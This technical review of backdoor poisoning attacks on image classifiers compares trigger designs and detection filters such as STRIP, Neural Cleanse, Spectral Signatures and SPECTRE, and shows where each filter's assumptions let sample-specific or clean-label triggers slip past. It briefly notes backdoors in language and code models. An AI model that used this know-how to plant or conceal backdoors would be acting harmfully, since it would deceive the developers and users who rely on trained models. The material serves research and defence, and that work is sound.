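# Sample-specific and clean-label backdoor triggers, and how well filters detect them

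## Backdoor attacks, triggers and labels

A backdoor attack hides a behaviour in a machine-learning model during training. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input carries a change that the attacker chose in advance (the trigger), the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. The attacker's answer is usually one of those classes, called the target class.

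Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard example in *BadNets*, where they built a road-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever a small sticker was present. To test this outside the laboratory, they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The doctored images used to train that model all carried the same sticker and a false label, and a defender can search the training data for either. Later attackers tried to remove one or both of these weaknesses by computing a different trigger for each image or by using only correctly labeled images. How well this hides the poison depends on what the defender measures, because triggers with different pixels can still produce a common signal inside the model.

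### How poisoned images teach a second rule

A classifier F turns an image x into a probability for each class, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. The developer collects a training set of N images, each with a label y, and runs an algorithm that looks for the parameters with the smallest total error:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the label. For each small batch of images, the algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Using any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss, whether the link between them is sensible or accidental.

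An attacker can exploit that with a handful of images. Suppose the attacker adds the same small mark to some pictures of dogs and ships, labels them all "aeroplane" and returns them to the training set. In the rest of the data a dog's shape predicts "dog", so the shape doesn't help the model fit the mislabelled images, but the mark fits all of them. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) explains that mislabelled poison works so easily because the image's other features do not point to the target class and so do not compete with the trigger. The model learns one rule for objects and another for the mark. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the second rule, because clean images never carry the mark.

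The second rule leaves traces inside the network. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last list before the decision, called the latent representation, summarizes the image, and the final layer uses it to choose the class. When Gu and colleagues averaged the activity of a late layer in one of their road-sign models, they found three groups of neurons that became active only if the trigger was in the picture. Many filters search for such traces, and they can do this without finding the sticker itself.

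### The two baseline attacks

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the insertion of a trigger in a form that covers most simple cases:

x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m

Here x is the clean image, p is a pattern, m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern replaces the original pixel where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0.

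In BadNets, the attack named after the 2017 paper, the mask is 1 inside a small patch and 0 elsewhere. For handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a patch of one bright pixel in a corner of the image and tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong label. In every test, the model gave at least 99.91% of triggered digits the intended wrong label, and its error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only on clean data.

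The second baseline, Blended, comes from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017). It spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture. The mask has the same small value α at every pixel, so the formula reduces to αk + (1 − α)x, where k is the overlay. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a square of random noise as overlays. They tested the attack on a face-recognition system trained on around 600,000 images of 1,283 people, where 115 poisoned images, about one in five thousand, could raise the attack's success rate above 80%.

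Patch and overlay attacks each use the same p and m for every image, although a patch is compact and easy to see, while an overlay is diffuse and easy to miss. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, finds that defenders still test against these attacks most often.

### Measuring an attack and a filter

An attacker wants a model that looks healthy and responds to the trigger. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, measures the first. The attack success rate (ASR) measures the second. It is the share of triggered test images that receive the target class t:

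ASR = Pr( F(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t )

T is the operation that adds the trigger. The condition at the end restricts the test to images from outside the target class. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) include this condition in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, but the formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), counts every test image. With ten classes of equal size, a model with no backdoor would then score about 10% by correctly classifying images of the target class. Small differences in ASR between papers may therefore reflect only the choice of formula.

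The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that the attacker poisons. Qi and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. It has 50,000 training images, so a poisoning rate of 0.3% means 150 poisoned images. At that rate, BadNets reached an ASR of 100% with a clean accuracy of 93.8%, and Blended reached an ASR of 93.5% with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. A model trained on unpoisoned data had a clean accuracy of 94.1%, at most half a point higher, and a developer would be unlikely to notice that difference.

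The poisoning rate can mislead when all the poisoned images are in one class, as they are when the attacker alters only images already in the target class. For such attacks, *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports the share of the target class that is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the whole set is 10% of one class. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, poisoning every image in the target class would poison only 1% of the data.

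A filter flags suspicious training samples for removal. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples it flags. Both must be interpreted relative to the poisoning rate. In the CIFAR-10 example, an FPR of 1% means removing about 500 clean images to find 150 poisoned ones, which is tolerable. A TPR below 100% can matter much more. Qi and colleagues ran a filter called Activation Clustering on German road-sign images with Blended poison at a rate of 1%, or roughly 390 images. The filter caught 95.6% of the poisoned images and missed about 17. A model retrained on the filtered data still assigned 71.8% of triggered images to the target class. The same paper counts a TPR above 80% as a successful detection, so a "success" in a table of detection rates need not mean that the backdoor is gone.

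### Does the trigger vary, and are the labels true?

In a dirty-label attack, poisoned samples are given the target label although they show something else. In a clean-label attack, the labels still look correct to a person. Either kind of attack can use the same trigger throughout or vary it from image to image. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* that earlier attacks did not combine varying triggers with clean labels. Attacks that varied the trigger still mislabelled images, so a person checking the data could spot a cat labelled as a dog, while clean-label attacks reused one trigger, which software could find. Zhu and colleagues designed their attack, BAAT, to avoid both kinds of detection.

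ISSBA, from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), is the usual example of an attack that varies its trigger from sample to sample and uses false labels. Narcissus, by Zeng and colleagues, uses a fixed trigger and true labels.

| | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| **Same trigger on every image** | BadNets: one patch, stamped on images from other classes | Narcissus: one optimised pattern, added only to images of the target class |
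| **Trigger computed from each image** | ISSBA: invisible noise that a neural network generates afresh for each image | BAAT: an edited attribute, such as a hairstyle, that looks different on each face |

Blended belongs with BadNets. Nguyen and Tran's input-aware dynamic attack, which generates a new pattern for each image, belongs with ISSBA. DFST also belongs with ISSBA, and it repaints the whole image in a chosen style, such as sunset light. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*.

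"Sample-specific" is loosely defined. Cheng and colleagues require only that the difference between the triggered image and the original not be constant. This includes Blended, where the difference is α(k − x) and so depends on the image x, although the overlay k never changes. Li and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the trigger itself must differ between any two images, but a difference of a single pixel is enough. Their definition also doesn't specify what happens when a trigger from one image is applied to another.

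Nguyen and Tran close that gap with a stricter condition. Write g(x) for the trigger that their generator produces from image x, and B(x, g(x)) for the image with its trigger inserted. They require

F(B(xᵢ, g(xⱼ))) = yᵢ whenever i ≠ j

A trigger is non-reusable if an image carrying another image's trigger still receives its correct class. This matters for defences that guess a trigger and test it on a batch of clean images, because the test would reveal a trigger that varies between images but still works when moved, but would miss a non-reusable one.

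Neither condition concerns the latent representation. The model must still assign every image with its matching trigger to the same class, and it may well do so through a common internal signal. A filter that examines the latent representation does not need to move a trigger from one image to another.

### Who trains the model

In a poison-only attack, the attacker changes the training data but not the training procedure. Chen and colleagues assume an insider on a data-collection team who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. Zeng and colleagues imagine a user who supplies doctored photographs of their own face to a face-recognition project. Yang and colleagues, in 2026, assume a similar attacker, a malicious contributor with no control over the model. Papers differ on how much the attacker knows. Qi and colleagues grant knowledge of the victim's architecture, training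 algorithm and possible defences, which makes for a harder test than Chen and colleagues' setting. In all these cases, the victim trains the model and therefore holds the poisoned data.

In a training-control attack, the attacker trains the model and hands over the finished version. Nguyen and Tran assume the attacker fully controls training and the customer receives the infected network as is. In Cheng and colleagues' scenario, the attacker publicly releases the DFST model alongside many harmless ones but keeps the program that generates the trigger secret. Controlling training lets the attacker do things that poisoning data alone does not, such as adding a loss term that forces triggers to differ or repeatedly retraining the model to make the backdoor harder to find.

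ISSBA is poison-only, which Li and colleagues present as an advantage over the input-aware attack. In the BadNets threat model, Gu and colleagues assumed that customers outsource their training and that the attacker can alter the training procedure at will. They changed training settings in some trials, but they planted the backdoor by poisoning the training set, and later researchers have treated BadNets as a poison-only attack.

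The division also affects how much poisoned data a defender should expect. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an attacker who can only contribute data must keep the poisoning rate low, typically 5% or less, to avoid alerting the developer, while a malicious developer can poison most or all of the training data. Abad and colleagues found that defence papers most often test rates of 1% and 5%. Those tests fit the contributor's attack but give little evidence of how well a defence works against a malicious developer.

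In the input-aware attack and DFST as published, the victim has no training set to filter. Researchers who test filters against these attacks therefore have to change the threat model. Qi and colleagues, for example, include the input-aware attack in a benchmark where the defender receives a poisoned dataset, with triggers in 0.3% of the samples, and trains the model. This is a reasonable experiment on varying triggers, but the attacker no longer controls training, so a filter's success there does not carry over to the original attack.

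### Where a defender can step in

A defender can examine the training data, the finished model, or each input at run time. Nguyen and Tran use this division but set aside the first option because their victim never sees the training data. Someone who downloads a model can still inspect or repair it before use and screen the images that users submit. A developer who trains on collected data can do all three.

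Removing poisoned samples from the training data is practical because, as Qi and colleagues point out, the developer can then train any architecture by any method on what remains. Yet nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work on a model after training, and about a third act during training. Purely pre-training defences are rare, but their rarity understates the interest in filters. Abad and colleagues class Spectral Signatures, a well-known filter, as an in-training defence because it requires a model trained on the data. Most of the older filters work this way. The defender lets the attack succeed on a trial model, then uses that model's response to each training image to decide which images to remove.

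## How conventional defences look for poison, and what they assume

A defender with a backdoored model can look for two kinds of evidence. A trigger has an unusually strong effect on the model's answers, so the defender can disturb, move or reconstruct it and watch how the answers change. STRIP, SentiNet and Neural Cleanse work this way. Poisoned images also tend to form a separate group in the latent representation, which Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE are designed to find. All seven methods date from 2018 to 2021 and were designed mostly for patches and overlays.

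### Testing what the trigger does

In a patch or overlay attack, the trigger overrides nearly everything else in the picture. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, poisoned a set of German road-sign images with 200 triggered pictures, about 0.5% of the data, all taken from one class. The model then assigned the target class to 54.6% of triggered images from all the classes, although the trigger had appeared on only one kind of sign in training. When they put the trigger on random pictures that belonged to no class, the model assigned the target class to at least 98.7% of them.

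*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) exploits this to screen inputs while the model is in use. The defender has a clean reference set, a small set of samples known to be unpoisoned. For each incoming image x, the defender draws N images at random from this set, blends each one with x to obscure its content, and has the model classify all N blends. In one illustration with handwritten digits, a clean 8 blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 gets different answers, but the same 8 with a small square in the corner is classified as a 7, the target class, every time.

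The defender summarises the predictions with Shannon entropy, a measure of how widely a probability distribution is spread:

Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ

Here yᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for the nth blend. If a ten-class model gives one class 99% and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.11 bits. If it gives every class 10%, the entropy is 3.32 bits. The defender flags x when H is at or below a threshold. Choosing the threshold requires no triggered examples. The defender computes H for clean images, fits a normal distribution to the values and sets the threshold to give an acceptable false positive rate. For one CIFAR-10 model, clean images had an average H of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and a 1% false positive rate put the threshold at 0.28.

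H averages the uncertainty within each prediction without comparing the predictions to each other, which is slightly different from how Gao and colleagues describe it, as the randomness of the predicted classes. If the model assigned a hundred blends of a clean image to ten different classes, each with 99% confidence, H would still be about 0.11, and the defender would flag the image. STRIP therefore works only if blending leaves the model unsure about clean images, as it did in these experiments.

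STRIP also needs a trigger that still controls the model's output when another picture is blended over it. The size of the trigger matters little, and STRIP could detect a Hello Kitty overlay that covered the whole image. But blending alters the trigger, so one that must match the image beneath it may stop working. Gao and colleagues limit their claims to triggers that work on any input. For these triggers, the defender needs the model's output probabilities but not its internal workings. Ten blends were enough for a road-sign model and took about 6 milliseconds to create and classify.

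*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) keeps the suspicious part of the image and changes everything around it. It first uses Grad-CAM to find the region that most influences the prediction. The later layers of an image classifier produce feature maps, coarse grids that record where each learned feature appears in the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly the predicted class's score depends on it, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive values. The defender then cuts out the area where the resulting heat map exceeds 15% of its peak.

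That area may include an ordinary object as well as the trigger. To separate them, the defender divides the picture into segments, notes which other classes the model assigns to the segments, and subtracts those classes' heat maps. In a photograph of a face with a trigger in the corner, this should remove the face and leave the trigger.

The defender then pastes the remaining region onto clean images and counts how many receive the same class as the suspicious input. A large harmless region can also produce a high count just by covering the object, so the defender pastes the same shape filled with random noise and records the model's average confidence. A trigger changes many answers, while noise in the same place leaves the model confident. The defender plots the count and the average confidence for known clean images, fits a curve along the upper edge of the points and flags any input that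 lies too far beyond it.

SentiNet assumes that a trigger is compact and still works when pasted onto another image. It would miss a Blended overlay, which has no separate region to cut out. It would also miss a trigger that doesn't work on other images, even if the trigger occupied a clearly visible region.

Neural Cleanse doesn't require a triggered image at all. The defender starts with a finished model and some clean images, and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class t, the method of Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, amounts to a search for a mask m and a pattern p:

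minimise over m and p: Σₓ L(F(x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term is small when the pattern sends every image to class t. The second is the L1 norm of the mask (the sum of its values), which grows with the pattern's area and opacity. λ sets the balance between them. Such a pattern exists for every class, since pasting a picture of a ship over the whole image, for example, will usually make the model classify it as a ship. For the target class, though, the attacker has already taught the model a shortcut, so the search may find a pattern of only a few pixels.

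The defender looks for a class whose norm is abnormally small compared with the others. The anomaly index is a norm's distance from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. Suppose the median norm is 100, the median distance from it is 5 and one class has a norm of 20. That class's index is 80 / 7.4, or about 10.8, far above the usual cutoff of 2. A class with a norm of 90 would have an index of only 1.3.

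The search assumes that one fixed pattern works on images from every class. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods of this kind look for static patterns in the pixels and miss triggers such as a change of image style. The comparison assumes that the trigger is small and that most classes are clean. Gao and colleagues note that large triggers evade Neural Cleanse. They also infer from its published results that it stops working when more than 36.9% of the classes have triggers of their own, which makes sense for a test that treats the median class as normal.

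A trigger can defeat all three methods even when it is identical in every image. In the TaCT attack, Tang and colleagues added "cover" images, which carried the trigger but kept their correct labels, alongside the usual mislabelled ones. The model then had to learn a narrower rule, in which the trigger works only on images from a chosen source class. With 2% mislabelled images and 0.1% cover images, the model assigned 97% of triggered images from the source class to the target class, but only 12.1% of those from other classes. This made blending, pasting and searching across all classes much less useful. All three methods depend on the trigger having the same effect on every image, which identical pixels do not guarantee.

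### Looking for a second group in one class

A defender who has the training data can look for the trigger's effects on a model instead of the trigger itself. They train a model on the suspect data, record the latent representation of each image and group the representations by label. Those in a clean class should form one population, while those in the target class should form two, because the model classifies ordinary images by their own features and poisoned ones by the trigger.

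*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) separates the two populations by clustering the activations of the last hidden layer. Distances become less informative when a vector has thousands of entries, so the method first reduces each image's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which rewrites the data as a combination of statistically independent signals. It then runs k-means with two clusters. This algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

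K-means splits every class in two, including the clean ones, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether a split indicates poisoning. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose three such rules.

Exclusionary reclassification was the most reliable of the rules tested for deciding whether a cluster is poisoned. The defender removes one cluster, trains a new model without it and uses that model to classify the removed images. Let l be the number of images the model assigns to their given label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. If l/p is below 1, the defender treats the cluster as poison. In one test on handwritten zeros, the ratio was 0.01 for the poisoned cluster and 15.18 for a cluster from the clean version of the class.

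A cheaper rule compares the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30 in these tests, while most classes with 15% poison split 85/15. If the defender believes that an attacker could poison at most a certain share of a class, they can flag any cluster smaller than that. The remaining rule uses the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the other cluster, b:

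s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A high average score means two clusters describe the class well. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but one poisoned class of road signs scored only 0.09, the same as its clean version.

Exclusionary reclassification is the only one of these rules that depends on wrong labels. The new model will classify a truck labelled "deer" as a truck, and the ratio will show the mismatch. But it will classify a correctly labelled deer with a trigger as a deer, so the poisoned cluster will pass. The size and silhouette rules can still work if k-means has separated the poison.

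Whether k-means separates the poison depends on how much there is and how far it lies from the clean images. K-means aims to minimise the squared distances between points and their cluster centres. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class and d the distance between the averages of the poisoned and clean groups. Separating the two groups reduces the average squared distance by ε(1 − ε)d². Cutting a clean, bell-shaped cloud in half along its widest direction, where its standard deviation is σ, reduces it by about 0.64σ². By this rough calculation, separating the poison gives the larger reduction when d exceeds about 2.8σ in a class of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images. If only 1% of the class is poisoned, d must exceed about 8σ. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, a 2021 survey, gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, which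 leaves poisoned and clean representations poorly separated.

Spectral Signatures replaces the clusters with a score for each image. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, compute the average latent representation R̄ of a class, subtract it from each image's representation R(xᵢ) and find v, the direction in which the results vary most. The outlier score is the squared distance from the average along that direction:

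τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Suppose a class has 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, and the poisoned images are shifted by d along one direction, ignoring all other variation. One eleventh of the images are poisoned, so the average lies one eleventh of the way from the clean group to the poisoned group. Each clean image then scores (d/11)², or about 0.008d², and each poisoned image scores (10d/11)², or about 0.83d². The poisoned images score a hundred times higher because the clean group is much larger, which keeps the average close to it.

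Real representations vary in many directions, and v points towards the poison only if the poison adds enough variance. Its contribution along the line between the two groups is again ε(1 − ε)d², or about 0.083d² in the example. Tran and colleagues prove that a cutoff along v will separate nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean data if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where μ_D and μ_W are the averages of the clean and poisoned groups, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the averages must be about 8σ apart. With 1% poison, they must be more than 24σ apart. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the method may work at smaller distances, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker uses less poison.

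In the experiments, the trace was often strong. When Tran and colleagues added triggered planes to the "bird" class, the average representation, which had a length of 78.8, moved by only 6.2. But the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The same method failed on raw pixels, where the trigger was barely noticeable. Training had amplified the trigger's signal in the representations because it was so useful for predicting the label.

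The defender supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes one and a half times that number from the top of the ranking in every class, and retrains the model. The method doesn't determine whether an attack has taken place, so on CIFAR-10 a limit of 500 means discarding 7,500 images, about 15% of the data, even if none of it is poisoned.

The score does not depend on whether a label is correct, but Tran and colleagues' explanation of the signal does. They argue that the latent representation must carry a strong trace of the trigger because the trigger has to change the image's class. A correctly labelled image already has features that support its label, so the trace may be weaker. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), whose poison looks correctly labelled, Spectral Signatures found no poisoned images for most of the class pairs tested. The method is still in use,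 and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

### When natural variation hides the poison

Spectral Signatures can miss poisoned images even when they form a clear group. For example, the clean images in a class might have a standard deviation of 10 along direction A and 1 along direction B. If the attacker's 500 images are shifted by 5 along B, five times the clean standard deviation, they raise the variance along B from 1 to about 3.1. The variance along A is still much larger, at 100, so v points along A, where clean and poisoned images look alike.

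Whitening corrects this by dividing each direction by its natural spread. The variance along A falls to 1, the variance along B stays at 3.1, and v now points towards the poison. The defender must know how clean images vary, but the class they want to examine may contain poison. SCAn and SPECTRE estimate the clean variation in different ways.

SCAn, from *Demon in the Variant*, learns it from other images. Tang and colleagues write each latent representation as

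r = μₜ + e

where μₜ is the identity of class t, shared by all its members, and e is the variation of the individual image. In face recognition, the identity is the person and the variation includes pose and expression. They assume that e follows the same distribution in every class, since different people smile and turn their heads in similar ways. The defender can then estimate its covariance matrix S, which records how much the representation varies in each direction, from a clean reference set.

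Next, the defender fits two descriptions to each class. In one, all images share a single centre μ. In the other, each belongs to one of two groups, with centres μ₁ and μ₂ and the same variation S. An iterative procedure assigns images to the groups, re-estimates the centres and repeats until the assignments settle. The defender compares the two descriptions with

J = Σᵣ [(r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μⱼ)]

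where μⱼ is the centre of the group to which the image belongs. Each term is a squared distance measured in units of natural spread, which is the same correction that whitening makes. J is large when two centres fit much better than one. Even a clean class will usually fit two centres a little better, so the defender rescales J and compares it with the values for other classes, using a median-based index like the one in Neural Cleanse. A value above e², about 7.4, marks the class as poisoned, and the group assignments show which images to suspect.

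Tang and colleagues built SCAn to detect TaCT, whose poisoned images overlap with clean ones in a simple two-dimensional view of the latent representation. SCAn instead assumes that most classes are clean and that the defender has a trusted sample, although a sample as small as 0.3% of the dataset was enough in one test. It also assumes that images vary in the same way within every class. This suits faces and road signs. It is less obviously true of general objects, since a dog can change shape by curling up but a lorry can't, though SCAn also worked on two collections of everyday objects. SCAn treats poison as a second identity within a class, which fits dirty-label attacks best. A clean-label image already has the identity of its class, so a second centre can appear only if the trigger itself shifts the representation.

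*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) does not use a clean reference set. It estimates the clean average and covariance from the suspect class itself, using robust statistics, which are methods designed to give nearly correct answers when a minority of the data is corrupt. An ordinary estimate would count the poison's contribution as natural spread, and whitening would then reduce both A and B in the example to a variance of 1, erasing the difference between them.

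The number of samples needed for a robust estimate grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 dimensions but only 5,000 clean images per class, so they kept only the k directions with the most variance before estimating anything. The direction that separates the poison may be lost if k is too small, and the estimate becomes unreliable if k is too large. The defender therefore tries a range of values and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score after a trial removal of suspicious images.

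The score itself uses more than one direction. For a whitened representation h, it is

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Σ is the covariance of the whitened data, I is the covariance it would have without poison, and ‖Σ‖ is its largest variance. Tr(Q) is the sum of the directions' weights. A direction's weight grows exponentially with its excess variance. All directions count equally if α is 0, and only the one with the largest variance counts if α is infinite, as in Spectral Signatures. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which gives B e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of A in the two-direction example.

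Spreading the weight matters when the attacker uses several triggers. Hayase and colleagues tested an attack that divided the poisoned training images into groups, marked each group with a different pixel and combined all the pixels at test time. This simple form of varying trigger spreads the poison over several latent directions. With two pixels and 500 poisoned images, the ASR after filtering and retraining was 91.4% with Spectral Signatures and zero with SPECTRE.

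In the same experiments, the performance of Spectral Signatures depended heavily on the amount of poison. Against a single-pixel trigger, it cut the ASR to 0.4% when there were 500 poisoned images but left it at 88.0% when there were 250. With 125, filtering raised the ASR from 62.7% to 83.4% because the defender had thrown away clean images and kept the poison. SPECTRE removed the backdoor in all three cases.

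SPECTRE still needs the poisoned images to form a separate latent group, though the group can be less distinct. It also needs an estimate of how many images the attacker poisoned, since the defender again removes one and a half times that number. The defender takes the class with the highest average score as the target class, so this procedure will flag a class even when the data is clean.

### Unusual frequencies and dormant neurons

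Frequency-based detection can examine an image without a backdoored model. An image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine detail, and the discrete cosine transform gives the strength of each. In natural photographs, most of the strength lies in the broad patterns. A sharp-edged patch or pixel-level noise adds fine patterns. The defender trains a small separate classifier to distinguish the transforms of clean images from those of images with artificial triggers, then flags training images or inputs that resemble the second kind. The triggers can differ, but they must leave similar traces in the frequencies. A smooth pattern or a realistic edit may leave no unusual trace.

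Fine-Pruning repairs a model instead of identifying poisoned images. The defender runs clean images through the network and keeps removing, or pruning, the neurons that stay dormant until accuracy on a trusted test set falls by a chosen amount. The defender then fine-tunes the network by training it briefly on clean data. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) combine the two steps in *Fine-Pruning* because neither was a sufficient defence alone. Fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in dormant neurons untouched, because training on clean images changes those neurons little. Pruning fails if the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary classification.

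The method therefore works best when the backdoor depends on neurons that clean images rarely use, like the three groups that Gu and colleagues found in their road-sign model. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues object that the method lowers the model's accuracy and requires trusted data that may be expensive to collect.

### The assumptions side by side

A trigger computed separately for each image can undermine the methods marked "yes" in the first column of the table below, and correct labels can undermine those marked "yes" in the third. "Enough poison" means enough for the filter to detect the poisoned images as a group, which can be more than the attacker needs for a working backdoor.

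| Method | Same trigger effect on every image | Compact trigger | Wrong labels | Separate latent group | Enough poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **STRIP** | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **SentiNet** | Yes | Yes, one region | No | No | No |
| **Neural Cleanse** | Yes | Yes, small total area | No | No | No |
| **Activation Clustering** | No | No | For one of three rules | Yes | Yes |
| **Spectral Signatures** | No | No | Only in the explanation of the signal | Yes, along the direction of greatest variance | Yes |
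| **SCAn** | No | No | Only in the model of poison as a second identity | Yes, after correcting for natural variation | Yes |
| **SPECTRE** | No | No | No | Yes, after whitening | Yes, but less than Spectral Signatures |
| **Frequency detection** | No, but similar frequency traces | No | No | No | No |
| **Fine-Pruning** | No | No | No | No, but separate neurons | No |

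## Input-aware dynamic triggers

Two attacks from 2020 share the name "Dynamic" but vary the trigger in different ways. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes three designs that vary the trigger at random, regardless of the image. In the simplest, the attacker fills a small square with random pixel values and puts it at a random position from a fixed set. In the other two, a neural network turns random numbers into a pattern for the square. One of these also takes the target class as an input, so the attacker can aim for any class. The model learns to respond to any of the triggers on any image, so a trigger copied from one image still works on another.

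Nguyen and Tran compute the trigger from the image and train the model to ignore that trigger on every other image. The attack called "dynamic" in benchmarks is usually this one. Qi and colleagues use that name for it in their tests, as does trojanvision, a software library for backdoor experiments. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, call it "Input-aware" but class it as "static", because they treat "dynamic" and "sample-specific" as separate properties.

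The random squares have some practical advantages over input-aware triggers, each of which is a scatter of marks that works on only one image. Salem and colleagues point out that an attacker can print a square and attach it to a real object, and can make several triggers for the same image in case a filter catches the first.

### One image in three training modes

The input-aware attacker trains a classifier F and two generators. Each generator compresses a picture x into a short summary and expands the summary into a new picture of the same size. One generator produces the mask m, which sets where and how strongly the trigger appears, and the other produces the pattern p. The trigger is g(x) = (m, p), and the attacker inserts it with the same formula as a BadNets patch, written B(x, g(x)).

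Nguyen and Tran train the mask generator first and then freeze it. In trojanvision's version, a penalty on high mask values during this stage keeps most of the mask nearly transparent. The attacker then trains the pattern generator and the classifier together, adjusting both in each update, so the generator moves towards patterns that the classifier can easily recognise while the classifier gets better at recognising them.

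Each time a training image comes up, the attacker picks one of three modes at random. For example, the image might be a photograph of a car, and the target class "aeroplane". In clean mode, the classifier receives the photograph unchanged, with the label "automobile". In attack mode, the generators compute a trigger from the photograph, and the attacker adds it to the photograph and changes the label to "aeroplane". In cross-trigger mode, the attacker adds a trigger computed from another training image, such as one of a frog, and keeps the label "automobile".

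For an image x with label y, a second image x′ and a target class t, the classification loss is

L_cla = L(F(x), y) in clean mode

L_cla = L(F(B(x, g(x))), t) in attack mode

L_cla = L(F(B(x, g(x′))), y) in cross-trigger mode

In the main experiments, Nguyen and Tran used attack mode 10% of the time, cross-trigger mode 10% of the time and clean mode for the rest. They redrew the modes on every pass through the data, so the same car image appeared in all three modes during training.

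Both altered cars carry generated marks, but the correct output depends on whether a car's marks were generated for it, so the classifier has to compare the trigger with the image beneath it. The cross-trigger images serve a similar purpose to the cover images in TaCT, but they tie each trigger to one image instead of one source class.

### Keeping the triggers different

A generator can produce the same pattern for every image if no part of its loss favours variety. One of Salem and colleagues' generators had no such loss term and made nearly identical squares for handwritten digits. They fixed this by adding randomness to the generator's output.

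Nguyen and Tran build variety into their definition. They call an input-aware attack "strict" if its triggers are non-reusable and if, for some ε > 0,

‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ > ε whenever i ≠ j

The distance between two triggers must always exceed a fixed fraction of the distance between their images. Very similar images may therefore have similar triggers, but different images may not share one. For training, they turn the fraction upside down and use it as a diversity loss:

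L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

Suppose the car and the frog are 20 units apart. If their triggers are 10 units apart, the loss is 2. If the triggers are only 1 unit apart, the loss is 20, and it grows without limit as they become identical. The total loss is

L_total = L_cla + λ L_div

where λ sets the weight of diversity and equals 1 in the experiments. Minimising this total encourages the two strict conditions without guaranteeing either of them for every pair of images.

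The diversity loss measures the distance between generated triggers. It does not require them to produce different activations in the classifier's later layers, and attack mode trains the classifier to assign the same label to all inputs that carry them.

### Results on three datasets

Nguyen and Tran tested the attack on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits (MNIST) and German road signs (GTSRB). Cross-trigger accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when they carry another image's trigger.

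| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ASR** | 99.54% | 99.32% | 99.84% |
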